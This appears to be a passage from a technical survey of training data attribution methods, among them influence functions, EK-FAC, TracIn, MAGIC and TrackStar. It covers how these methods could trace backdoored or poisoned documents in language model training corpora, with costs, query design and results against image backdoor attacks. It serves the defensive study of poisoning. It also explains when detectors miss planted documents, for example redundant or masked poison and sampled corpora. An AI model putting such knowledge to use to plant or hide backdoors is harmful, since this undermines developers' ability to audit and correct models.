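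In the example of the mean, every number has a leverage of 1/10. The corrected estimate for a single planted 10 is 0.9/0.9 = 1, the exact effect of removing it. With two planted 10s, the estimate for each is 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. That is the exact effect of removing one of them, but the two estimates sum to 1.78, and removing both has an effect of 2. The correction accounts for an example's own contribution to the curvature but not for the contributions of the other planted examples.

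Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with logistic regression on images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the rescaled ones were close to the effect of refitting the model. The two kinds of estimate differed widely when the model had about as many parameters as examples, or more. They converged when there were many more examples than parameters, or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small.

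Rubinstein and Hopkins tested poisoning on a classifier that tells trucks from automobiles. They added a test image to the training data with the wrong label. After training, they estimated how removing the image would change the model's output for that same image. The rescaled estimates came much closer to the true change, while the ordinary ones were again too small. They conclude that such an attack could fool a detector based on ordinary influence. The test predicts the effect of an image already known to be planted, but it doesn't show where that image would rank among the other 9,600 images.

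A backdoor built from hundreds of documents is harder for the method. The theory assumes that the loss is convex and that different examples have little overlap in gradients and curvature, but documents that share a trigger overlap by design. The error bound also grows with the square of the number of examples removed. In practice, the correction may need a separate inverse Hessian for each document, except in logistic regression and similar models.

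### Damping and the assumptions that language models break

The derivation assumed that training reached the minimum of the average loss and that this loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neither assumption holds for a language model. Developers stop pretraining when the compute budget runs out, while the loss is still falling, and a neural network's loss has many valleys and flat stretches. The inverse of the curvature is enormous or undefined in flat directions, where the curvature is close to zero, and has the wrong sign in directions where the loss curves downwards.

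The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. This adds the same curvature λ in every direction, as if training included a penalty for moving away from the current parameters. The inverse then scales a direction with curvature c by 1/(c + λ) instead of 1/c, and λ must be large enough to outweigh any negative curvature.

Damped estimates can work on a small network that has not converged. Koh and Liang trained a 2,616-parameter classifier of handwritten digits and set λ to 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted changes in loss correlated with the measured changes at 0.86. But they measured each change by removing an image and continuing training from the existing parameters, and the result of that is easier to predict than the result of retraining from scratch.

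Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, argue that damping removes most of the curvature correction. In fine-tuned language models, they say, the Hessian is close to zero in most directions, so the damped inverse is close to I/λ. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so the method would only compare gradients. This would explain why methods with and without a Hessian often gave similar results in their tests. But the error in their approximation is about ‖H‖/λ², where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature, and this is small relative to 1/λ only if the largest curvature is well below λ. The argument therefore applies to heavy damping, and a few directions with high curvature can still affect the ranking when λ is small.

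They also object that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, whether the examples were harmless or harmful, but only the harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it complied with, from 0.24% to about 91%. This affects the influence formula less, because the formula multiplies the shift by ∇m and so depends on the shift's direction as well as its length.

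### EK-FAC

Even with damping, the Hessian of a language model is too large to store. For a model with 600 million parameters, it has 3.6 × 10¹⁷ entries. Koh and Liang instead solve for the product H⁻¹∇L(q) step by step, using only multiplications by the Hessian, which a program can do without storing the matrix. They compute this product once per query, and then each document requires one gradient and one dot product.

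EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the Hessian with something simpler. It uses a version of the curvature that is never negative and ignores interactions between layers, so every layer has its own smaller table. It then approximates that table by combining two much smaller ones, computed from the layer's inputs and from the gradients at its outputs. Finally it re-estimates the amount of curvature along each of the resulting directions. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, and the two small ones have 17 million each. As *Usable XAI* (2024) sets out, the score is a sum over layers l:

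influence(z) ∝ Σ_l ∇_l L(q, θ̂) · (G_l + λ_l I)⁻¹ ∇_l L(z, θ̂),

where ∇_l is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer l, G_l the layer's approximate curvature and λ_l its damping.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC to estimate influence and the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. It sets each layer's damping to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. To check the estimates, the researchers compared them with the result of adjusting the trained model under penalties that keep it close to its current outputs and parameters. Because they did not compare the estimates with retraining, good agreement shows that the curvature approximation is sound but does not show that the estimates predict how the model would behave if trained without a given document.

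EK-FAC needs only the finished model and a sample of training data, but its estimates do not reflect the course of training, including when the model was trained on a given document.

### Following the training run

TracIn starts from the training steps themselves. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, ask how much the loss on the query falls each time the model trains on a given document. Suppose that step t uses only document z and has a learning rate of η_t. The parameters then move by −η_t∇L(z, θ_t), and the query's loss falls by approximately

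η_t ∇L(q, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t).

Adding this up over all the steps that used z gives the document's score. No Hessian is involved.

Storing the parameters at every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up the products at a few saved checkpoints. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that this assumes the model sees every document once between consecutive checkpoints. In pretraining, the model may see a document only once in the whole run, so most of the products describe steps that never took place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that using only selected checkpoints can reduce accuracy. Even the full sum rests on unrealistic assumptions, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes, because real training processes many documents per step and uses more complicated update rules. Unusual documents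 with very large gradients also get scores that are too high, and a web corpus contains many such documents.

TracIn may still have an advantage when the planted documents are redundant. A planted document that appears before the model has learned the backdoor lowers the query's loss at that step, and this raises the document's score even if later documents would have had the same effect. Using an early checkpoint also raises the scores of planted documents that appear only later in training, because their gradients at that checkpoint are large as well. This misstates what each document did, but it could help a search if the developer kept checkpoints from before the model learned the backdoor.

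Unlike TracIn, unrolled differentiation accounts for how later training changes a document's effect. It treats the whole training run as one calculation and computes how the final parameters would change if a document had slightly less weight each time it appeared. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the result reflects details such as the learning rate schedule and the document's position in training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that the method doesn't require the model to have converged.

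A single direction with constant curvature c shows how unrolling relates to the other methods. After T steps at learning rate η, a constant small pull from one document has moved the parameter in proportion to

[1 − (1 − ηc)^T] / c.

This is close to 1/c, the value in the influence function, in a steep direction, where training has had time to converge. It is close to ηT in a very flat direction, so the shift grows with every step, as TracIn assumes.

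SOURCE makes unrolling practical by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the curvature and each document's gradient as constant within a segment. It therefore needs intermediate checkpoints and a separate curvature approximation for each segment. The gradients of planted documents probably change quickly while the model learns the backdoor, and a segment that spans this period would average over the change.

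MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It repeats the training run with the same initial parameters, data order and other random choices, then works backwards through the run. It starts with the gradient of the query at the final parameters. At each earlier step, it reloads the model's state and calculates how the weight of each document in that batch affected the query through that step. A document's influence is the sum of these contributions. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

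For one query, that is still far less than the roughly 440 trainings in the earlier random-subset search. But an exact derivative only describes the effect of small changes to the full corpus. Under masking, each planted document's true derivative is close to zero, so an exact calculation also gives a value close to zero.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a slight change to a document's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary steps before the tracked run is often enough to make training smooth, but the method then can't estimate the influence of documents used in those steps.

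### Starting from the query

Swapping the query and the training document doesn't change the result of the influence formula, as long as the curvature matrix is symmetric. A developer can therefore estimate influence by training the model a little on the query and measuring how much better or worse it then predicts each document. This only requires running the model on each document, not computing the document's gradient.

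Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, make two copies of the model. Ten training steps make the query more likely in one copy, and ten opposite steps make it less likely in the other. A rough, parameter-by-parameter curvature correction limits the damage to the rest of what the model has learned. A document's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies:

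score(z) = |L(z, θ₋) − L(z, θ₊)|.

The tests used small models trained from scratch on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and 2 million tokens of literature. The main test trains the original model for one step on the highest-ranked documents and measures the change in the query's probability. On Wikipedia, the new method's top ten documents changed it by 78%, compared with 57% for BM25, a standard word-matching search method, and 9% for TrackStar, a gradient method that compresses each document's gradient for storage. Ten random documents also changed it by 9%. TrackStar ran without its query-specific curvature correction, so its result may understate how well it can perform. With only the top document, BM25 did better than the new method.

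In a smaller test, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training samples for each of four queries and retrained. This raised the loss on the queries more than removals based on the other rankings did. The score uses an absolute value, which is a problem for tracing poison because documents that made the output less likely can rank as high as those that caused it. The main test also fails to distinguish them, since it counts changes in either direction.

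### Accuracy on random subsets

The most direct comparison of these methods comes from Quirke and colleagues, whose library includes several of them. Following the set-up of Ilyas and Engstrom, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the WikiText data set of Wikipedia text. They used 50 held-out passages as queries and retrained the model 400 times on subsets of the data. For each query, they compared the measured changes in loss with the summed scores of the documents involved. The table gives averages over the queries.

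| Method | What it uses from the training run | Linear datamodeling score | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every update | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 | 0.206 |

Methods that use more of the training run predict the effect of retraining better, and the improvement from SOURCE to MAGIC is much larger than the others. Part of that improvement may come from Ilyas and Engstrom's design, in which the retrained models keep the initial parameters and data order of the original run. A method therefore also gains by predicting the peculiarities of that one run, which suits MAGIC because it follows the run exactly. But MAGIC had an advantage on Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, as well as on GPT-2. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed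 a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses, while EK-FAC and another gradient method did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy declined when they removed as much as 20%, because the derivative describes only small changes.

A high score in this test does not show that a method would find rare planted documents. If a corpus contains 250 of them, dropping a random 1% of its documents removes two or three. Dropping 20% removes about 50, and there is almost no chance of removing the 100 or more that might break the backdoor, so the test almost never produces a model without it. The test measures how well a method predicts small effects spread over many ordinary documents, and a method could assign random scores to the 250 planted ones and still do nearly as well.

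A low score doesn't rule out a successful search either, because detection depends only on the top of the list, not on the order of the millions of documents below it. If the planted documents have very distinctive gradients, EK-FAC or TrackStar might still find them.

Removing the highest-scoring text is closer to the task of finding poisoned documents. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, most of them related to biosecurity. They removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest for performance on a biosecurity test, then retrained. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. So the scores identified text that affected test performance as a group, but that group was a tenth of the data.

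In an experiment by Li and colleagues, gradient-based methods became much worse at identifying harmful training examples as those examples became rarer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, then estimated which training example most influenced a harmful answer. With equal numbers, a plain gradient product ranked a harmful example first in 95% of cases. This fell to 29% with 60 harmless examples and 0.1% with 230. DataInf, which uses an approximate Hessian, fell from 92.5% to 7.3%. On Mistral, the gradient product did better with 230 harmless examples but reached only 21%.

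Comparing the internal states of Llama 2 did find the harmful examples, ranking one first in about 97% of cases at every ratio. Li and colleagues used fast approximations on fine-tuned models and didn't test EK-FAC, SOURCE or MAGIC, so their figures don't carry over directly. But even in their hardest case, 8% of the examples were harmful, compared with about one in a million in the web corpus example.

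### How far the methods agree

If several methods agreed closely, a developer could use the one that needs the least compute. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods. Four use gradients, three use the model's internal states, three use shared words, and two use separate text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five data sets, then used every method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and data set.

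The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. More surprisingly, so was the correlation between plain and Hessian-corrected gradient products. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a damped inverse Hessian hardly changes the ranking, though the result may depend on how the Hessian is approximated and damped.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between gradients adjusted to the Adam update rule and gradients with a Hessian correction, it was 56% on general instruction data and roughly 67% to 76% on the other four data sets. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings hardly correlate,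 and they advise anyone who wants a substitute that takes less compute to choose a method of the same kind.

The two results need a more cautious reading. The prediction fits a separate rule for each query using only the difference between two scores, so it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy is therefore about (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs on which two methods agree minus the share on which they disagree. An accuracy of 70% implies a correlation of about +0.4 or −0.4 on a typical query. If the average correlation over queries is still close to zero, the order is most likely partly reversed for many of them. A developer tracing one bad output wouldn't know whether the order was partly reversed for that query.

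In a search for poisoned documents, agreement between methods matters most at the top of the list. On a measure that gives extra weight to the highest ranks, only the two embedding methods agreed closely, so two gradient methods run on the same query may well produce different lists of suspect documents.

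## Scoring a whole pretraining corpus

To search a corpus with gradients, a developer has to compute a gradient for every document and compare it with the gradient of the bad output. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this for an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They searched the model's entire pretraining corpus, the 365 million documents (160 billion tokens) in the English part of C4, a cleaned web collection. Their method, TrackStar, combines several corrections that earlier methods had used separately.

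### From a document to a vector

TrackStar's score for a document z and a query q is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

score(z, q) = (G(z) / ‖G(z)‖) · (G(q) / ‖G(q)‖), with

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ) / √V).

Here ‖G‖ is the length of the vector G, V contains the optimizer's averages of squared gradients, P is a random projection, and R is a curvature matrix. The developer evaluates the second formula from the inside out.

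The parameters θ come from a checkpoint, and Chang and colleagues used the final one. Gradients at the end of training can be weak for things the model learned early, which they suspect happened with some very common facts. An earlier checkpoint may give a clearer signal, but each additional checkpoint requires another pass over the corpus. The choice of parameters is harder if the bad output comes from a fine-tuned chat model. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) computes the documents' gradients in the pretrained model and the queries' gradients in its fine-tuned version. This ignores whatever the fine-tuning data contributed.

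Next, the program runs the model forwards and backwards on each document and adds up the gradients of its tokens. For the query, it uses only the output tokens, not the prompt. TrackStar includes all parameters except the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. This discards a possible clue, since the embedding of a rare trigger token gets a gradient only from documents that contain the token. But a developer who knows the trigger can find those documents with a text search.

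Some parameters have large gradients on almost any text and would dominate the comparison. Optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor, which turn gradients into parameter updates, keep a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. TrackStar divides each gradient entry by the square root of this average. This also brings the gradient closer to the update that the document would cause in training. The division has to come before the projection, because the projection mixes the parameters together.

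The corrected gradient still has about 8 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, the gradients of all 365 million documents would fill almost 12 million terabytes. A random projection replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of randomly weighted sums of its entries. Dot products between these lists approximate those between the full gradients, with some random error.

A single projection matrix for the whole model would have 5 × 10¹⁴ entries, so TrackStar projects the gradient in pieces. It divides the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four and separates the two main parts of each layer, attention and feed-forward. This produces 16 gradient matrices. For each such matrix W, the program computes

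P₀ W P₁ᵀ,

where P₀ and P₁ are random matrices with 64 rows each. The result is a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, and the 16 tables together give 65,536 numbers per document.

R then takes the place of the Hessian. To compute R, the program multiplies the coordinates of each projected gradient in pairs and sums the products over many documents, so R is large in directions where gradients are large across much of the corpus. Multiplying a gradient by R^(−1/2) shrinks its components in those directions. The program does this to both the document and query gradients, so their dot product contains R⁻¹, just as the influence formula contains the inverse Hessian. TrackStar computes R separately for each of the 16 pieces, which takes a sixteenth of the memory of one full matrix.

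Chang and colleagues also adapt R to the type of query:

R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train.

R_train comes from the corpus and R_eval from a set of similar queries. Mixing them reduces the influence of what those queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. For C4, Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99, which affects roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 components. A developer searching for poison could suppress the backdoor's signal by building R_eval from a hundred triggered outputs, because the backdoor is what those outputs have in common. Ordinary prompts and answers in the same format would be safer, and Chang and colleagues note that R_eval doesn't have to come from the queries themselves.

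Finally, the program scales every vector to length one. Long documents tend to have large gradients, and without this step they would rank high for many unrelated queries. In the tests on factual questions, this scaling was one of the two corrections that mattered most. Scoring a document then takes one dot product between two vectors of 65,536 numbers. The scores run from −1 to 1. They rank the documents but no longer estimate how much the behaviour would change without a given document.

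Scaling has a drawback if most of a planted document is ordinary text. If the ordinary part's gradient is ten times as long as the harmful part's, and unrelated to it and to the query, the document gets only about a tenth of the score the harmful part would get alone. Scoring each token separately would help. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) links the poor results of gradient methods on redundant documents and distracting text to the scores of individual tokens, and gets better results by combining only a document's highest token scores. But an index with a vector for every token of C4 would be more than 400 times as large as one with a vector per document.

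### The cost of one pass

Scoring the corpus takes about as much computation as one epoch of training (one pass through the corpus), because both compute gradients for the same documents. By the rule used earlier, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 7.7 × 10²¹ operations to process 160 billion tokens, a third of them in the forward pass and the rest in the backward pass. Scoring also has to keep each document's gradient separate and project it, whereas training needs only the combined gradient of each batch. By a rough count, the projection adds about 5% to the computation.

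Chang and colleagues trained their model for two epochs, so scoring took about half as much arithmetic as training. For a developer who trains on each document only once, scoring would take about as much arithmetic as training.

Storage is the other large requirement. At four bytes per number, a document's vector takes up 262 kilobytes, and the index for C4 takes up 87 terabytes. No one has measured the index for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, but that corpus would be 94 times as large as C4, so its index would take up about 8 petabytes. This estimate assumes documents as short as those in C4, which average about 440 tokens. With 1,000 tokens per document, the index would be less than half the size. A pass over the larger corpus with the same model would take 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

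### Storing an index or streaming the corpus

Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, lets the developer choose between a stored index and streaming. To build an index, it computes the documents' gradients once and saves them. Any later query needs only its own gradient and a comparison with the saved ones. In streaming, the developer supplies the queries at the start. The program scores each document against them and then discards the document's gradient. It therefore needs little storage and doesn't have to compress the gradients, but a new query requires another pass over the corpus.

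For a single known output, streaming saves 87 terabytes of storage and takes no more compute than building the index. But the developer may well want to change the query after seeing the first results, for instance if the top documents match its format but not its content, so preparing many variants and scoring them together makes sense. Memory limits how many will fit, particularly without compression. Ruis and colleagues, who streamed their documents, could handle only about 80 queries at once.

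Reading a stored index takes most of the search time. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) timed an existing method, LoGRA, on 233,000 documents and 1,000 queries, and loading the gradients took 96% of the 211 seconds. At an assumed 10 gigabytes per second, reading 87 terabytes takes about two and a half hours and reading 8 petabytes about ten days, unless the developer divides the index among many machines. Bergson can also run an approximate search that compares the query with only part of the index, which is faster but may miss some of the planted documents.

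LoRIF reduces the amount of data by storing each table of numbers as the product of two thin ones. In its most compressed form, a 64 × 64 table takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. At that ratio, TrackStar's index for C4 would shrink from 87 terabytes to less than 3, with some loss of accuracy. Li, Le and colleagues recommend using some of the saved space for larger tables, because extra dimensions improved their results more than a closer approximation of each table. LoRIF took up 2.3 to 20 times less space than LoGRA at comparable quality.

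### Cheaper gradients and what they risk

Using fewer dimensions reduces storage and reading time proportionally, but hardly reduces the computation needed for the scoring pass. Chang and colleagues found that results for models of 154 million and 1 billion parameters levelled off at around 65,536 dimensions. Results for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at that point, but they stopped there because of memory limits.

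For rare documents, the main danger is random error. In an ideal random projection to d dimensions, the scores of unrelated documents scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. At 65,536 dimensions this is 0.004, and the highest of 365 million such scores would be about 0.023. At 4,096 dimensions the highest would be about 0.092. A planted document with a true score of 0.05 would therefore rank above the unrelated documents in the larger index but not in the smaller one. The score needed to rank above ordinary documents is probably higher in practice, since they are not all unrelated to the query and TrackStar's piecewise projection can add more noise.

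Scoring with a proxy model of 160 million parameters instead of a model of 8 billion takes a fiftieth of the operations, or a twenty-fifth if the developer has to train the proxy on the corpus first. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who used a 160-million-parameter model to find the tokens that contribute most to toxic output. Suppressing such tokens during pretraining made models of up to 1 billion parameters 4 to 10 times less toxic, and the small model's selection also worked for larger models trained on the same corpus. But they suppressed about 2% of all tokens, far more than a few hundred planted documents would contain. A proxy that has not learned the backdoor may also score the planted documents like any others. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sketching the Readout of Large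 Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that a smaller model's gradients may not match those of the model under investigation.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training small matrices added to its layers. Computing gradients only for these matrices makes each document's gradient orders of magnitude smaller to store, according to Quirke and colleagues. The whole model still has to run forwards and backwards, so compute falls much less than storage. This approach suits data used to train the added matrices. But the matrices didn't exist during pretraining, so their gradients may miss some of what the model learned from the pretraining documents.

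*Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to imitate rankings based on LoRA gradients. The encoder processes documents 18 times faster than the fastest comparable substitute. But it learns from examples, so it could miss a planted document whose effect on the model is unlike that of any example.

Ran and colleagues use only the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into probabilities for the next token. This gradient depends only on that state and the error in the predicted probabilities. Both are available after the forward pass, so the method skips the backward pass, which accounts for about two thirds of the operations. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the index was 28 to 112 times smaller than that of RapidIn, an earlier gradient method. The main risk is that documents match the query only because they share words with it. In a small example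 with a query about a cat asleep on a blanket, comparing the errors directly ranked "Cat food, blanket orders" above "Feline dozing on coverlet". A second comparison, which takes the similarity of words into account, ranked them correctly.

GRASP, by Min and colleagues, also uses values from the output layer. In the retraining experiments described earlier, preparing the stored values took 0.27 days, compared with 2.2 days for TracIn. By default, GRASP summarises each sequence using at most its last 32 tokens. That may be enough to judge the general value of web text, but a planted passage near the start of a long page could have little effect on the summary.

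### Why a sample is not enough

Scoring only a sample of the corpus would also save compute, but it would miss most of the planted documents. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million 512-token documents for models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used a sample because ranking a whole pretraining corpus, even for one query, would have taken about as much compute as pretraining.

A random 5 million of C4's 365 million documents is 1.4% of the corpus. If an attacker had planted 250 documents, the sample would contain

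250 × 5/365 ≈ 3.4

of them on average, and about one sample in 30 would contain none. Even a perfect ranking of the sample would find only 1.4% of the planted documents. In the earlier example, preventing the backdoor required finding 60% of them, so the developer would have to score at least 60% of the corpus.

If three planted documents all reached the top of the list and shared a string, a text search for that string could still find the rest. This is much less likely to work in a larger corpus. At C4's average document length, 15 trillion tokens make about 34 billion documents. A sample of 5 million would contain 0.04 planted documents on average, so about 96% of such samples would contain none.

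The sample worked well for Ruis and colleagues because they wanted to know what kinds of documents help a model solve simple mathematical problems, and how these differ from the documents it relies on for facts. A random sample contains plenty of pages that explain, for example, how to calculate the slope of a line, and a document that influenced one such problem usually influenced others of the same type. Factual answers depended more on specific documents, and whether the sample included those was more a matter of chance, as it is for planted documents.

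### Larger models and current software

Since 2024, researchers have applied gradient methods to larger models, but the runs in the table did not use larger collections of text.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Text scored |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 365 million pretraining documents |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million sampled pretraining documents |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |
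| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | 512 sequences of 512 tokens |

The last row reports a speed test of a software library, run on four graphics processors in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The test shows that the calculation fits into memory for a very large model, but it doesn't show that anyone has searched a corpus with one. dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library in the paper's tests.

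Of the three competing tools, Bergson is the most direct way to run the procedure described here, because it includes the first open-source version of TrackStar. LogIX can also compress and store gradients, but it can't split a model across several processors, so it can't handle the largest models. Kronfluence can split the model and provides EK-FAC, but it doesn't compress the documents' gradients or store them for later queries.

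dattri-LLM can also save gradients during the original training run, when the program has to compute them anyway. This would avoid the separate scoring pass. The developer would have to pay for the storage before there was any sign of an attack, and each gradient would come from the model as it was when it read that document. Comparing all of them with a query from the finished model would mix different stages of training. As with TracIn, though, this could help to expose planted documents that arrived early.

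## Tracing an observed bad output to its documents

If a developer can reproduce a bad output, any trigger must be somewhere in the prompt. The developer can then rank training documents by their influence on the output, by the words they share with it, or by whether they show the same behaviour in different words. The best method depends on what the attacker wrote.

### Building the query

For a gradient method, the query consists of a prompt x and an output q. The measure is usually the log-probability of the output given the prompt,

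log P(q | x) = log P(q₁ | x) + log P(q₂ | x, q₁) + …,

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the output's tokens. The prompt affects every term but has no term of its own. If its tokens counted too, documents that merely resemble the user's question would score highly.

Often only part of the output is bad. When an AI agent explains a task and then runs a malicious command, the developer should include only the command's tokens in the influence calculation. These tokens contribute unequally because the strength of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore adds very little. The first few tokens of the command, where the model departs from its normal behaviour, usually contribute most.

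A single output also has accidental features, such as its topic and wording, which can raise the influence scores of unrelated documents. Averaging the gradients of several bad outputs reduces this effect. If the developer samples outputs from the model and keeps only the bad ones, the average approaches the gradient of log P(bad | x), where P(bad | x) is the probability that the model behaves badly on prompt x. This works only if the model sometimes behaves well. If every output is bad, the probability is 1 and can't rise, so the average shrinks towards zero and leaves only noise. A strong gibberish backdoor comes close to this. A better query in that case is an ordinary sentence that should have followed the prompt. The backdoor makes this sentence less likely, so the developer can look for the documents that raised its loss.

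For behaviours with no fixed text, the developer can build the query from graded answers, as described earlier, usually with another language model as the judge. If r is an answer's grade and r̄ the average grade, the query's gradient is the average over the samples of

(r − r̄) ∇log P(q | x).

Documents that make high-graded answers more likely then get positive scores. If only one answer in 50 is bad, a hundred samples will contain about two bad answers, and the estimate will be poor. The judge's biases also affect which documents the search finds. For example, a judge that gives higher grades to longer answers will lead the developer to documents that teach the model to write long answers.

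The developer can also subtract the same prompt without the trigger. The measure becomes

log P(q | x with trigger) − log P(q | x without trigger).

Suppose a trigger makes the model answer in German. Any German page makes a German answer more likely, with or without the trigger, so the subtraction lowers its score. A document that connects German with the trigger keeps more of its score. The calculation needs only one extra gradient, which the program subtracts before it scores the corpus. But the bad output is very unlikely without the trigger, so by the 1 − P rule its gradient there can be much larger than the gradient with the trigger and may dominate the difference. Alternatively, the program can keep the trigger in both terms and subtract the log-probability of a normal answer.

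Even a well-built query may not find a poisoned document, because models also make mistakes without an attacker. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 factual questions that their model had answered wrongly and searched the corpus for passages that influenced the wrong answers. For 28.5% of these answers, they found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, where the answer key had "comedian". Many more passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. When the model gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages was a website notice that repeated "only available in English" over and over.

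### Delta-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tested a contrast of this kind on poisoned image classifiers. Their method, Delta-Influence, needs only one test image that the model misclassifies because of the attack. It uses EK-FAC to estimate influence and has five steps:

1. Compute the influence of every training image on the wrong prediction.
2. Make several altered versions of the test image. Each combines a random label with an ordinary distortion, such as a blur, a rotation or a change of colours.
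3. Compute the influence of every training image on each altered version, and subtract the original score.
4. Flag a training image if its score drops by more than a chosen threshold for nearly all the versions.
5. Remove the flagged images and retrain.

A planted image connects the trigger with the attacker's label. When the label changes, the image no longer supports the prediction and its influence collapses. The influence of a clean image may rise or fall with each alteration, so it seldom drops far for all of them. In one test with 125 poisoned images among 50,000, the scores of the poisoned images dropped consistently, while the clean ones showed no clear trend. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign that would turn these drops into rises. The method makes sense if a positive score means that an image supports the prediction.)

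The researchers tried three attacks. BadNet puts a small patch in the corner of some training images and changes their labels. The frequency trigger also changes labels, but spreads a nearly invisible pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew adds an invisible pattern and leaves the labels correct. The researchers used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes) and Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs. In the CIFAR tests, they poisoned between 0.25% and 1% of the training images.

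| Data and attack | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall | Delta-Influence precision | Delta-Influence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
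| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |

Retraining without the images that Delta-Influence flagged brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six tests. EK-FAC alone did so in three, as did activation clustering, which looks for two separate groups in the model's internal representations of a class. The other baselines (spectral signatures, a frequency-based detector and TRAK, another gradient method) did no better. Li and colleagues write that Delta-Influence always had the highest precision, but the frequency-based detector had a precision of 10.2% and a recall of 93.6% against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10.

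In that test Delta-Influence found fewer than a fifth of the poisoned images, but removing them ended the attack. Removing the other four fifths instead left it fully effective. The researchers conclude that only a few of the images made the attack work. The comparison isn't quite even, because the first removal also took out about 2,800 wrongly flagged clean images, while the second took out none. The frequency trigger, by contrast, survived unless nearly all the poisoned images were removed, so the recall a developer needs varies greatly between attacks.

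Changing the label and distorting the image both mattered. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found every poisoned image, but with a precision of 6.3%. Distorting only the image raised precision to 28.9% but found just 26.4% of the poisoned images. Using more affected test images also helped. Against BadNet on Imagenette, precision rose from 49.0% with one test image to 66.7% with five, and hardly any further with ten. Requiring a high score on most of the test images also improved EK-FAC, raising its precision from 26.6% to 48.9% with ten images.

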